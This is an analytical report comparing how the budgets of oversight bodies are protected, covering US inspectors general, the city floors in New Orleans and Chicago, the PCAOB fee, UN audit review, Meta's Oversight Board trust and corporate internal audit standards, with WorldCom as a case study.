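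The autumn shutdown is an obvious alternative cause of the fall in reports. All 43 days of it fell within the 182 days for which the Partnership counted reports. If every auditor and investigator had stopped work, they would have lost about 24% of the working period, more than the percentage fall in audit reports and nearly as much as the fall in investigative reports. The real effect was probably smaller, since some staff work through a shutdown and others can catch up afterwards. The Partnership takes the shutdown into account when it discusses late semiannual reports but does not adjust the report counts for it. A count for April to September 2026 would be a better test.

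The baseline may also be too high, because it includes years when some offices, such as AmeriCorps's, had temporary pandemic money for extra audits. On the other hand, a long audit published in late 2025 may have been nearly complete before the staff left, so some of the effect of their departure may not have appeared yet.

The effects of leadership changes are harder to separate from those of staffing, because an office can publish less as a result of its leader's choices as well as its vacancies. The President dismissed 11 of the 13 cabinet departments' IGs, and by the time of Piper's analysis more than 70% of the IG posts that require Senate confirmation were vacant, compared with 32% when he took office. Employees told NOTUS that colleagues were avoiding sensitive subjects for fear of the consequences. At Veterans Affairs, the new IG, Cheryl Mason, stopped issuing public alerts about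 urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. Mason said that the alerts were burdensome and had little effect, and that she alone makes the final decisions.

According to House Oversight Democrats, the Education Department also withheld documents from its inspector general's office, cancelled the office's interviews with staff and insisted that department lawyers attend any new ones. HUD OIG reported that between April and September 2025 it supported Immigration and Customs Enforcement and public safety task forces in Washington and Memphis. This work may have left its investigators less time for their usual cases.

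The number of reports also does not measure their quality or importance, since a review of an entire department and an inspection of a single building each count as one report. The Partnership acknowledges this but sees little reason to think that offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious reports. It also notes that in the last six months of fiscal 2024, the four offices with the largest later declines reported 189 convictions and $155 million saved or recovered through investigations. Some of those cases might have gone ahead with fewer investigators, but probably not all.

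### Voluntary departures and software

Many staff left by choice, and some would have retired anyway. The IG's office at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, lost 17 staff, of whom 14 accepted deferred resignation and three retired or took other jobs, according to Reg Report's *Despite realizing $2.76 billion in monetary recoveries, agency watchdog loses 17 staff* (2025). The IG, Jennifer Fain, reported that the office had reorganised and reassigned some important duties but was prepared to meet its responsibilities.

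Fain's account suggests that not every departure means a dropped audit. But an IG has reasons to sound confident, including the morale of the remaining staff. It is difficult to say how many of those who left would have stayed without the offer or the threat of layoffs. Even a voluntary resignation can do harm, because the office has less capacity if it cannot hire a replacement.

Figures for OPM's own workforce, which is separate from its IG's office, suggest that voluntary departure schemes can remove a lot of experience. GAO found that OPM shrank by 35% between December 2024 and March 2026, and that 59% of those who left took deferred resignation, while 10% were laid off. More than half of those who left had at least 11 years of federal service, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps*.

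Government Executive reported in July 2026 that some IGs say they now put preventing fraud ahead of responding to it. If an office stops a bad payment before it goes out, there may be no case to investigate and no report to count. Better software could make it easier to stop such payments and let fewer auditors check more transactions. An IG who claims to put prevention first should be able to show how many payments the office stopped and how much money that saved.

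The Treasury plans to replace some of its IG's staff with data analysis tools in fiscal 2027. The office had already lost 31% of its staff and was issuing fewer than half as many investigative reports as before, so the tools would have to make up for those losses as well as for the 14 further posts that the Treasury wants to eliminate. The fall in reports came before the plan was due to take effect, so it does not show that the plan will fail.

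## Budgets set by formula, fee, outside body or trust

Most cuts to federal IGs' funding come from people who can choose the amount, such as the President, OMB, or an agency head who decides how much of an assessment to pass on. Some governments and one large company have tried to limit the audited body's control over its overseer's funding. Two US cities fund their IGs with a fixed share of the city budget. A Florida county and a federal regulator have relied on fees. The UN has an outside committee review its auditors' budget, and Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust.

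### New Orleans's share of the general fund

New Orleans voters amended the city's charter in October 2008 to guarantee money for the IG's office and for the Ethics Review Board, which appoints the IG. The charter works as a local constitution, and only voters can amend it. *The Independence of New Orleans' Ethics Program* (City Ethics, 2009) quotes the original text, which gave the two bodies at least 0.75% of the general fund operating budget, the budget that pays for most day-to-day city services. The mayor could not veto the appropriation. The council could depart from the percentage only after a natural disaster or in other extreme circumstances, and only by a unanimous vote.

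The IG's office originally included a division that monitored the police. After a long public dispute, the IG and the police monitor agreed in 2015 to separate, and the council called a November 2016 vote on how to divide the guaranteed money (New Orleans City Council, *Regular Meeting*, 2015). The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *History Of The OIG* now lists the office's share as 0.55%, and the police monitor's minimum is 0.16%. If the total is still 0.75%, the ethics board gets the remaining 0.04%.

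The general fund budget for 2026 was $799,750,000, according to the New Orleans City Council's *Budget, Audit, and Board of Review Committee Meeting*. The IG's floor for the year was therefore:

0.55% × $799,750,000 = $4,398,625.

The same calculation gives the police monitor $1,279,600.

The city's adopted budget apparently fell short of both amounts. According to the New Orleans City Council's *Budget/Audit/Board of Review Committee Meeting Summary* (2026), a council committee recommended in April 2026 moving $408,009 to the IG's office, and another $156,532 that seems to have been for the police monitor, to comply with the charter. The $408,009 was about 9% of the IG's floor. The shortfall may have been an honest mistake, since the council had reworked the budget late the previous year. But it lasted more than three months into the year, which suggests that even when the charter sets a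 floor, someone needs to check the sum before the budget passes.

The charter guarantees the office's total funding but leaves the council some control over how the office uses it. The New Orleans City Council's *Budget, Audit, Board of Review Committee Meeting Summary* lists another 2026 ordinance, which would move money within the IG's office from operating costs to staff pay. An IG who wanted to end a contract and hire an auditor instead would apparently have to ask the council to pass an ordinance.

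### When the base shrinks

A percentage rises with the city's revenue, so nobody has to argue each year for an increase to match inflation. But the city's revenue has little to do with how much auditing it needs. Ed Quatrevaux, the city's IG from 2009 to 2017, gives an example in *A Cautionary Tale* (Quatrevaux 2019). Hackers attacked the office in 2015, and it needed a security expert, a new web host and new equipment. The general fund happened to grow that year, and the office's share of the growth paid for them. Without that money, he wrote, the office could not have responded as quickly or as well.

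The office fared worse in 2026. The outgoing mayor's October 2025 draft budget showed that the city had to cut $222 million because revenue estimates had come in low, according to the civic group CBNO's *Mayor-Elect Moreno presents her 2026 Budget Proposal*. Each $100 million cut from the general fund lowers the IG's budget floor by $550,000, so closing the whole gap with such cuts would have lowered it by about $1.2 million. The council instead covered part of the gap with new revenue, as it announced in *Council Unanimously Adopts Revised Budget Stabilized by New Revenue and Targeted Reductions* (New Orleans City Council, 2025).

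A city in financial trouble probably needs more auditing. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *Annual Work Plan 2026* (2025) put the Finance Department among the city's five riskiest bodies, partly because of concerns about budget stability. The office had identified 136 city bodies to assess for risk but lacked the staff to assess them all each year. It selected 20 for 2025, and at that rate it would need almost seven years to cover all 136.

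There is a decent case for letting an IG's budget fall when the city's does. A guaranteed dollar amount would force deeper cuts to ambulances and rubbish collection, and an IG who escaped every cut might lose public support. A city could make the drop more gradual by applying the rate to the average general fund over several years. Suppose the general fund stays at $1 billion for two years and then falls to $800 million. A floor of 0.55% based on the latest year would fall from $5.5 million to $4.4 million, but one based on a three-year average would fall only to about $5.1 million, which would give the office time to adjust.

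Because the floor is based on the general fund, New Orleans could lower it without amending the charter by moving spending from that fund to separate funds, even if the city's total spending stayed the same.

### A minimum that became the usual amount

A legal minimum can also become the expected budget. New Orleans had always given its police monitor the minimum, according to The Lens' *Increased funding and role for independent police monitor on hold*, a local news report from late 2022. The mayor's draft budget for 2023 again proposed the minimum, roughly $1.2 million. The monitor, Stella Cziment, asked the council for $1.8 million because her office expected to take over much of the police oversight then done by federal monitors. Her request was about 0.24% of the general fund, 50% more than the charter required.

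The New Orleans Ethics Review Board objected to the way Cziment had made her request. Its general counsel, Dane Ciolino, agreed that the office needed more money but did not want her to have to "crawl on her hands and knees" for it each year. He described a hypothetical council that threatened to withhold $500,000 unless the monitor investigated the mayor's bodyguards. The board's *ERB resolution on proposed ordinance granting OIPM additional responsibilities* (2022) records its unanimous decision that the office should not take on more investigative duties until the charter provided enough money for them.

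Councilman JP Morrell, who had proposed the new duties, doubted that annual funding from the council would threaten the office's independence. He also pointed out that voters might reject a charter amendment. Ciolino's worry is reasonable, since politicians can take away money above the floor. But a charter floor is as hard to raise when the work grows as it is to cut, and his remedy left an underfunded office waiting for a referendum that it might lose. Morrell put both the money and the new powers on hold while he talked to the board.

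A protected budget does not protect the IG's job either. In October 2016, a year before Quatrevaux's term ended, the ethics board voted to fund a national search for an IG. He believes his investigations of the Sewerage and Water Board prompted the vote, and he writes that the ethics board's new chair had not disclosed a contract to do legal work for that agency. Quatrevaux is not a neutral source, since the search was for his replacement, but his account describes a way to put pressure on an IG without changing the office's budget.

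### What Chicago counts toward its floor

Chicago sets a minimum budget for its inspector general in the city code, which the council can amend by ordinance. Under the Municipal Code of Chicago's *2-56-010 Establishment*, the IG's office must receive at least 0.14% of the city's annual appropriations, "as adjusted". According to *Office of Inspector General* (2023), an analysis by the watchdog nonprofit Better Government Association, the adjustment removes payments to separate local bodies known as sister agencies, and pension payments above their 2014 level. If the adjusted appropriations were $10 billion, the minimum would be $14 million.

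The Chicago Office of Inspector General describes the floor as protection against retaliatory budget cuts. An official angry about a report would have to shrink the rest of the city's budget too, or persuade the council to change the ordinance, to reduce the IG's budget below the floor. So far the council seems to have changed the ordinance in the office's favour, since the rate in the Chicago City Council's *Amendment Concerning Funding for Office of IG* (2014) was only 0.1%. A less friendly council could use the same procedure to lower the rate.

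It could also keep the same rate and change what counts as funding. The Better Government Association's *departmental budgets fall short of mandatory minimums for city oversight agencies* (2025) found that Chicago's oversight bodies met their floors only because the city's budget office counted estimated pension and benefit costs for their staff. The Better Government Association notes that the city pays those costs from citywide lump sums and does not treat them as part of a department's budget for any other purpose. The estimate is also usually too high because it assumes that oversight employees earn the city's average salary. They tend to earn more, and benefits cost proportionally less for better-paid staff.

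If the floor is $14 million and the city estimates the benefits at $3 million, it needs to give the IG only $11 million for salaries, training and other expenses.

The method is hard to defend because the city treats pensions differently on each side of the calculation. It leaves pension payments above the 2014 level out of the base when it calculates what it owes the IG, but counts pension costs when it calculates what it has paid. The city could reply that benefits are a real cost of employing an auditor, and the code's reference to appropriations "available to pay for the expenses" of the office might well include them.

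The Chicago Office of Inspector General reports that its 2026 budget is $14,297,022, with 118 posts. That is only 0.6% more than the $14,216,049 the mayor proposed for 2024, when the office was to have 124 posts. In the *Statement of the Inspector General to the City Council Committee*, the IG said the 2026 proposal would eliminate three posts and substantially reduce training. The floor may have prevented a deeper cut, but it did not keep the budget in line with staff costs.

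Chicago uses a different base for the Civilian Office of Police Accountability, which investigates complaints against the police. The office's budget must be at least 1% of the police department's appropriations, excluding grants. This makes some sense because a larger police force probably needs more oversight. But a cut to the police budget would also lower the office's minimum budget, even if complaints stayed the same or rose.

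### Palm Beach County's bill to its cities

A fee can fund an overseer outside the general budget if those who owe it pay. In November 2010, voters in Palm Beach County, Florida, approved an IG to oversee both the county and its municipalities. The county commission and the other bodies under the IG's authority were to share the cost. The county then adopted an ordinance and billed all 38 municipalities, but more than a dozen refused to pay, according to Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal (2016).

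The ordinance required the municipalities to budget for and pay an amount set by the commission, according to the Palm Beach County League of Cities' *Legal Report, January 2017* (2017). The municipalities that sued argued that the charge was an unlawful tax, that it invaded their power over their own budgets, and that they were protected by sovereign immunity, the doctrine that a government body does not have to answer claims in court unless it has consented.

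A trial court ruled for the county in March 2015. On 21 December 2016 the appeal court unanimously reversed the ruling, holding that sovereign immunity barred the county from charging the municipalities, according to Palm Beach County's *Lawsuit Regarding Inspector General Funding*. The county had relied on the referendum, but the court found that the voters' approval had not created a contract between the county and the municipalities or waived their immunity.

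Stacey Singer reported in the Coastal Star, a local newspaper, that the unpaid bills had reached nearly $5 million by October 2016. Her colleague Dan Moffett put the IG's office's annual budget at about $3 million, so the municipalities owed more than a year and a half of its running costs. Singer wrote that the office had struggled for years to fill posts and carry out its audits, until the county agreed to cover the missing payments temporarily. The lawsuit therefore reduced the office's capacity long before the municipalities won it.

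The municipalities told the court that they accepted the IG's oversight and objected only to the county's power to bill them. An elected town council has good reason to resist a charge that another elected body can set. But bodies under the IG's authority could weaken the office by not paying, and in the meantime a critical audit of a town that owed the office money could look like a way of collecting the debt. A county could avoid this by paying for the office itself and recovering the cost through its own taxes, if the law allows.

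### A fee on companies, with a federal approver

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has had no such trouble collecting its money. Congress created this nonprofit corporation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The Act lets it charge an "accounting support fee" to listed companies and to brokers and dealers. Most of the payers are the audit firms' clients, so an audit firm under inspection cannot cut off the board's funding by refusing to pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, must approve the budget and the fee.

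| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Accounting support fee | About $375 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
| Staff at year end | 864 | 817 (planned) | −5.4% |

Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB* gives the budgets for the two years, and Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* gives the fee and the staff numbers. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of the 2026 fee, and brokers and dealers $25.7 million. Since the fee fell by more than the budget, the board must get about $56 million from other sources.

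The PCAOB proposed in October 2025 to cut its board members' salaries by 20%, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). By the time it adopted its budget on 19 December, the cut had grown to 52% for the chair and 42% for the other four members. Thomson Reuters reported that the reductions followed pressure from the SEC. The PCAOB (2025) announced a budget of $362.1 million, subject to the SEC's approval, and the SEC approved that amount on 22 January 2026.

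The board changed its proposal before the SEC voted, so the SEC did not have to reject a budget. Anyone comparing only the board's formal request with the SEC's decision would conclude that the SEC had cut nothing. The same thing can happen with a federal IG's published request if the IG first lowers it to an amount that others will accept.

The pay cuts themselves saved little. Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* put the chair's expected 2026 pay at about $323,000 and each other member's at about $317,000. The percentage cuts imply that the five salaries fell by about $1.3 million in total, or 3% to 4% of the $37.6 million reduction. The cuts may matter more as a signal to board members, who lost about half their pay, that the SEC thinks the board spends too much.

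SEC chairman Paul Atkins openly used the budget to restrain the board. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) called the reduction an "initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission". He also described SEC oversight as a check on the board's authority over audit firms and on the risk of excessive burdens. According to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), he compared the fee to a tax on public companies.

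A body that can charge companies hundreds of millions of dollars should not be the only judge of how much it needs, and the SEC is a much better judge than the audit firms would be. The PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, defended the budget as good stewardship of the fee in Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. Thomson Reuters did not consider the 9.4% cut major, and the board may still inspect audit firms well with less money.

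But those who want to influence the board's budget can still put pressure on the SEC, which approves it. An audit firm that wants fewer inspections has no vote on the budget, but it can try to persuade the SEC, whose leadership changes with the administration. The fee protects the board from payers who refuse to pay, but not from an SEC that wants it to do less.

### Advice from the UN's audit committee

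An outside body, the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, reviews the budget of the UN's internal auditor, the Office of Internal Oversight Services. The committee compares the office's budget proposal with its work plan and makes recommendations to the General Assembly, where all member states vote. Those recommendations first go through the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which examines the whole UN budget.

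An outside reviewer can be more persuasive than an auditor who complains about a cut to their own office. Its judgement is also better grounded than a fixed percentage, because it can ask which audits the office has planned and how many staff they need.

The UN Independent Audit Advisory Committee's *Internal oversight*, dated 5 June 2025, endorsed the UN oversight office's proposed 2026 budget as submitted, though it urged the office to make sure that high-risk areas got enough attention. In September the Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed reductions across the UN under a reform programme called UN80. The committee then had to review revised estimates for the office, and it issued a second report on 16 October, according to a list it published.

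The UN General Assembly finished its budget negotiations on 30 December. It approved $3.45 billion for 2026, $270 million less than in 2025, with almost 19% fewer posts, IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 billion budget for 2026 reflects deep cuts* reports. According to *UN80 reform* (2026), an article by the International Service for Human Rights, a nonprofit that tracks the UN, the resolution largely followed the budgetary committee, which had endorsed Guterres's proposal and gone further.

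In its later report on the 2026/27 peacekeeping budget, the UN Independent Audit Advisory Committee noted that the oversight office, like other departments, was working under the reduced budgets proposed in September. The Assembly therefore did not keep the budget that the committee had endorsed in June, although the committee had a chance to comment on the lower figures before the vote.

It would be hard to exempt the auditors completely when their organisation is losing almost a fifth of its posts. But the committee also wrote that it considered the general reductions when judging whether the office had enough resources, which weakens its advice. Member states already know how much they are willing to pay, and they need an outside reviewer mainly to tell them what adequate auditing would cost. If the reviewer lowers its standard to fit the available money, they may not learn how much oversight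 they are giving up.

### Money that Meta cannot take back

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds its Oversight Board through a trust. The board reviews some of the company's hardest decisions about what users may post and makes recommendations on company policies. Meta announced $130 million for the trust when setting it up in 2019 and later committed another $150 million. The Oversight Board said that Meta could not take the money back and that the trust could use it only to fund, manage and oversee the board's operation.

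This gives the board stronger protection than any of the public bodies has, while the money lasts. If a decision embarrasses Meta, the company cannot take back its contribution or have the trustees spend it on something else. The board also does not need an annual vote to use what the trust already holds.

However, the trustees cannot make Meta contribute more. In 2024 the company committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026), which cites Reuters. In May 2026 the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced a "top-up" to the irrevocable trust to secure the board's operations through 2028, but did not give the amount (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*).

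TechYes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026) gives a less favorable account, relaying a report by the newsletter Platformer. According to that report, the top-up was $13 million, and Meta had already reduced the board's funding earlier in 2026 and was planning further cuts for 2027 and 2028, after which it might stop funding the board altogether. This account is second-hand, and Meta may change its plans. The reported reduction is hard to reconcile with a minimum of $30 million a year, unless Meta had been paying more than that. If the $13 million figure is right, it would cover a little over five months at the 2024 rate.

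An irrevocable trust protects the money already in it, but a company can still put pressure on an overseer by letting the balance run down. Board members who want the board to survive beyond 2028 have a growing reason to keep Meta willing to pay as that date approaches. A trust that covered the board's spending from investment income alone would avoid this problem, but it would need $750 million to spend $30 million a year indefinitely, assuming a 4% return after inflation. Meta's first two commitments totaled $280 million.

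Meta also controls some of what the board needs besides money. Carozza's announcement included Meta's renewed commitment to refer difficult cases, answer questions about them and respond publicly to recommendations. Without cases or information from Meta, even a well-funded board could do little.

### How the arrangements compare

Only Meta's trust secures money for more than a year ahead, but Meta, the company under review, decides the amount. The public overseers' funding can change every year, although in New Orleans and Chicago the minimum is a fixed percentage of the city's budget.

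| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who releases the money | How long it is secure | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans IG: share of the general fund | The charter fixes the rate; the council adopts the budget to which it applies | The city | The rate lasts until voters change it, but the sum changes every year | Voters; under the 2008 text, a unanimous council in an emergency |
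| Chicago IG: share of the city budget | The code fixes the rate; the city's budget office decides what counts | The city | The sum changes every year | The city council |
| Palm Beach County IG: charge on municipalities | The county commission | Each municipality, by paying its bill | Only while the municipalities pay; a court ended the charge in 2016 | County voters and the commission, within limits set by the courts |
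| PCAOB: fee on companies and brokers | The board proposes and the SEC approves | The companies and brokers that pay the fee | One year | Congress |
| UN oversight office: outside review | The General Assembly, after advice from two committees | The UN's administration | One year | The General Assembly |
| Meta's Oversight Board: irrevocable trust | Meta | The trustees | Through 2028, according to the board | Meta can stop contributing but cannot take back what it has paid |

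## Audit committee control of an internal audit budget

Most companies have no funding formula or trust for their internal auditors. Internal audit is a company department funded from the same budget as sales or engineering. It checks whether the company's controls work, such as the rules on who may approve a payment or open a database. The outside auditor, by contrast, is an accounting firm that examines the company's financial statements for investors. The head of internal audit, called the chief audit executive, looks to the audit committee for support. This is a committee of the board whose members are normally not managers.

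The chief audit executive typically drafts an annual audit plan and estimates its cost. The finance department collects this estimate along with every other department's, and senior executives may push to lower it before the audit committee sees it. These executives are placed much like the head of a federal agency, while the committee is closer to Congress.

In some ways a chief audit executive is better off than an IG. No law keeps the chief audit executive from asking the committee for more money, and the committee can agree at its next meeting, without passing a bill. But the committee's approval of a budget is only an internal decision and lacks the legal force of an appropriation. If the finance department later freezes hiring, it generally breaks no law, and the public is unlikely to hear about it.

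### What the professional standards require

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body, writes standards for internal auditors. The current version, *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), took effect on 9 January 2025, according to *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), a guide by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The UK's public sector adopted the standards in April 2025.

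The Standards set out what internal auditors "must" do and separately list "essential conditions" that the board and senior management should meet. The UK government (2025) described these conditions as the key difference from its previous standards. But the IIA is a professional body with no authority over a company's directors, so it cannot make a board provide the budget that it can tell a chief audit executive to request.

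Under the conditions on independence, the chief audit executive reports directly to the board, which authorises appointment to and removal from the post. The board only gives "input" to senior management on the chief audit executive's performance and remuneration, which leaves senior managers considerable influence over the pay of the person auditing them. Each year the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that the unit is independent, or report what has impaired its independence.

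A budget cut can count as an impairment. The IIA's example is a cut that leaves the unit unable to fulfil the responsibilities in its charter, the document that sets out its authority and duties. Like the "substantially inhibit" test for IGs, this threshold can exclude smaller harmful cuts, especially if the charter is loosely worded.

On money, the conditions have the board approve four things:

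- the internal audit charter
- the audit plan
- the budget
- the resource plan, which covers matters such as staffing and technology

The chief audit executive must draw up a budget large enough to carry out the audit plan, including training, technology and tools, seek the board's approval for it, and report any significant later changes to the plan or budget. The chief audit executive decides how much detail the board sees, so an audit committee could approve a single total without learning how many auditors it pays for.

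### Reporting a shortfall

The chief audit executive must assess whether the unit has enough resources to fulfil its mandate and complete its plan. If it does not, the chief audit executive must develop a strategy for getting more and tell the board what the shortage will affect and how the unit will deal with it. The Standards require "prompt" notice of the effects when money is short. If the unit has too few staff, the chief audit executive must either find a way to get more or tell the board and senior management in good time what the unit will not be able to do.

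The IIA suggests comparing the resources the plan needs with those the unit has. Suppose a plan needs 14,000 hours of work, and the unit has eight auditors who can each provide 1,500 hours. The unit then has 12,000 hours and is 2,000 short. If contractors charge $150 an hour, the committee can either spend another $300,000 or drop about a seventh of the planned work.

The IIA also recommends that the plan list the next audits the unit would do if it had more money. The list is useful because it shows directors what they are giving up, much as the AmeriCorps IG's itemised request did for Congress. Because this is only a recommendation, a chief audit executive who wants to avoid an argument with the chief financial officer can leave the list out.

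The Standards are much less exact about the board's duties. At least once a year, the board should discuss whether the unit has enough people with the right skills, consider the effects of any shortage, and "engage" with management on a remedy. The Standards set no minimum budget or staffing ratio and no deadline for fixing a shortage.

This flexibility is reasonable because a bank and a chain of bakeries need different amounts of auditing, and a chief audit executive may ask for more than the company needs. IIA–Australia's *Resourcing Internal Audit* (2023) also says there is no simple formula for the budget. It notes that audit committee charters typically have the committee advise the board or chief executive on whether resources are adequate, which gives the committee less control than setting the amount would.

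### What happens if the board does nothing

If the board or management rejects one of the essential conditions, the chief audit executive must explain, with examples, how this could harm the unit's work, and should discuss alternatives that might achieve the same result. If the board, management and the chief audit executive agree that the condition is unnecessary, the chief audit executive must record the reasons and what will compensate for its absence.

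If they cannot agree, the chief audit executive may conclude that the unit cannot conform with the Standards. The chief audit executive should then document why the board or management refuses, share the document with both, and make it available to the outside assessor who periodically reviews the unit's quality.

The procedure ends there, without releasing any money or giving the chief audit executive an appeal to shareholders or a regulator. The written record may still have some effect, because directors would have trouble explaining after a fraud why they ignored a clear warning. But if nothing goes wrong, few people outside the company will read it. By contrast, the law requires the President to publish an IG's original request.

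The IIA's definition of "board" also creates a problem for small or founder-run organisations. The term normally means a board of directors, an audit committee or a similar body, but it can refer to the head of an organisation that has none of these. A chief audit executive in such an organisation could follow the Standards by asking for money from the person whose decisions most need checking.

### The stock exchange rules

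Companies listed in the United States face additional rules that depend on the exchange. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires an internal audit function, but Nasdaq does not, although many of its larger companies have one, as Cooley's *NYSE Proposes Extending Internal Audit Transition Period* notes.

The NYSE manual (2026) requires a listed company's audit committee to have at least three members, all independent of management, and to help the board oversee internal audit's performance. The exchange also expects the committee to discuss internal audit's responsibilities, budget and staffing with the outside auditor. For newly listed companies that have not yet set up an internal audit unit, this discussion covers "management's plans" for the unit's budget and staffing, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2013).

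The discussion gives the committee a second opinion from a firm that knows the company's accounts. But it does not require the committee to approve the budget, and it sets no minimum size for the internal audit unit. The committee could leave the budget unchanged even if the outside auditor said the company needed twice as many internal auditors.

The NYSE may soon give newly public companies much longer to set up an internal audit function. Before 2013, companies going public had to have one when they listed, according to the SEC (2013). The exchange then gave them a year. In August 2026 the SEC gave notice of an NYSE proposal to extend that to five years. Goodwin's *NYSE Seeks to Extend Internal Audit Transition Period to Five Years* (2026) reports that the exchange cited the other demands on management at newly public companies and the difficulty of building an audit unit while a company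 is still growing.

A company that changes its systems every few months is hard to audit and may have few people to spare, but rapid growth is also when controls are most likely to fall behind the business. The comment period closed on 8 September, after the SEC had received more than 100 letters. The IIA (2026) asked for at least 30 more days. CFO Brew's *Auditors oppose NYSE proposal to push back internal-audit timeline* found that internal auditors, who have a professional interest in the requirement, were unhappy with the plan.

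Under the proposal, a newly listed company would still need an audit committee, but for up to five years the committee could be overseeing the design of an internal audit unit with no auditors.

### The guarantee for outside auditors

Congress gave audit committees much stronger control over outside auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a listed company must provide appropriate funding, "as determined by the audit committee", for its outside auditor and for any advisers the committee employs. The committee may hire independent lawyers and other advisers whenever it decides it needs them. These rules apply to companies listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq, but not to private companies with no listed securities.

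Management has no vote on the audit fee. If the audit committee agrees to pay an accounting firm $10 million for the audit, the chief financial officer cannot cut the fee to $8 million to meet a savings target.

In its 2003 rule implementing the Act, the SEC reasoned that a committee that needs management's consent to pay an adviser may be less willing to challenge management, and so may an adviser who depends on management for payment. The SEC also required companies to pay the committee's ordinary administrative expenses, because depending on management for that money could likewise make the committee less willing to challenge it.

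Some commenters wanted to limit this power. The SEC's *Summary of Comments* (Minton, 2003) records one request to let the full board set reasonable funding limits and two to add the word "reasonable" to the rule. Six commenters opposed limits, arguing that the full board would naturally monitor the committee, and the SEC set none. Another commenter pointed out that in Chile the shareholders set the audit committee's budget, which also keeps management from controlling it.

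The reasoning applies equally to internal auditors, who depend on management for their pay. But the funding clause covers only the outside auditor and the committee's advisers, not the company's own audit staff.

| | Outside auditor | Advisers to the committee | Internal audit unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the amount | Audit committee | Audit committee | The board approves it under the IIA's Standards; the NYSE requires only a discussion |
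| Does Sarbanes-Oxley make the company pay that amount? | Yes | Yes | No |

The SEC considered making audit committees directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the internal auditor. Six commenters supported the idea, saying that an internal auditor would otherwise lack the independence to report wrongdoing. Ten opposed it. According to Minton, they worried that it could overwhelm the committee, although many still wanted the committee to have broad oversight. Four preferred that the internal auditor report to both management and the committee. The SEC took no action because opinion was divided.

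The opponents had a point. A committee of three part-time directors can negotiate one contract with an accounting firm, but it would struggle to manage the hiring, pay and equipment of 50 employees. Internal audit also works for management, which needs to know whether its controls are failing. Still, a narrower rule would have avoided most of the extra work by requiring the company to fund whatever internal audit budget the committee approved, while the chief audit executive continued to run the unit.

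A committee can partly close the gap by using its power to hire advisers. If it suspects fraud in a division, it can engage a forensic accounting firm and make the company pay. It could also hire a firm to estimate, independently of management, how many internal auditors the company needs. But a committee hires an outside firm after somebody has noticed a problem, and the firm rarely knows the company as well as the internal auditors do.

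### WorldCom

An internal audit unit with fewer than 30 people and little support uncovered a huge accounting fraud at WorldCom, one of the largest US telephone companies. Cynthia Cooper, who led the unit, reported to the audit committee but also to the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, who was directing the fraud.

WorldCom had been recording some operating costs as long-term investments, which inflated its reported profits. In June 2002 Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit that was about to expose this. She refused and took the matter to the chair of the audit committee. On 25 June the company announced that it had misstated about $3.8 billion, and the total later grew much larger.

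In his first report, in November 2002, WorldCom's bankruptcy examiner, Dick Thornburgh, listed a lack of resources among the weaknesses of WorldCom's internal audit unit. The unit also spent most of its time on operational audits, which look for savings and inefficiency, and left the financial statements largely to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2003 a special committee of WorldCom's board reported that the audit committee had met for as little as three to five hours a year, so it could hardly have examined the internal audit budget in any depth.

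The case is better evidence that auditors need access to directors and the freedom to choose their work than that they need a bigger budget. The false entries for these costs ran for five quarters before Cooper's team found them, but extra auditors might have spent that time on more operational audits. Cooper already had enough staff to find the fraud once she looked in the right place.

The IIA now says that independence is impaired when, for example, a chief audit executive reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which that officer also runs. It recommends reporting administratively to the chief executive instead. This would not have helped much at WorldCom, because a jury later convicted its chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, of taking part in the fraud.

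Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act about a month after WorldCom's announcement. WorldCom's internal auditors had found the fraud, which its outside auditors had missed. The Act gave audit committees control over payments to outside auditors but not over the internal audit budget.

### Do committees raise internal audit budgets?

Carcello, Hermanson and Raghunandan (2005), in *Factors Associated with U.S. Public Companies' Investment in Internal Auditing*, analyzed survey responses from 217 mid-sized companies. They found that internal audit budgets were larger where the audit committee reviewed them, after controlling for company size, debt, industry, inventory and cash flow.

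*Audit Committee Characteristics and Investment in Internal Auditing* (Barua, Rama and Sharma, 2010) reports more mixed findings. Among 181 companies registered with the SEC, those whose audit committees met more often spent more on internal audit, but those whose committees included auditing experts or had longer-serving members spent less. Perhaps experts can do some of the checking themselves, or can tell when a unit is asking for too much. They may also trust the outside auditor more because many of them have worked for audit firms.

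*Serving Two Masters* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2010) examined how internal audit units used their budgets, drawing on 134 usable responses to a survey of chief audit executives at large US companies. It measured the audit committee's influence relative to management's over the unit's reporting, its budget and the dismissal of its head. Where the committee had more influence, the unit devoted a larger share of its budget to work on internal controls. That share may matter more than the total, since a generous budget is of little use to a committee if management directs most of it to cost-saving projects, as largely happened at WorldCom.

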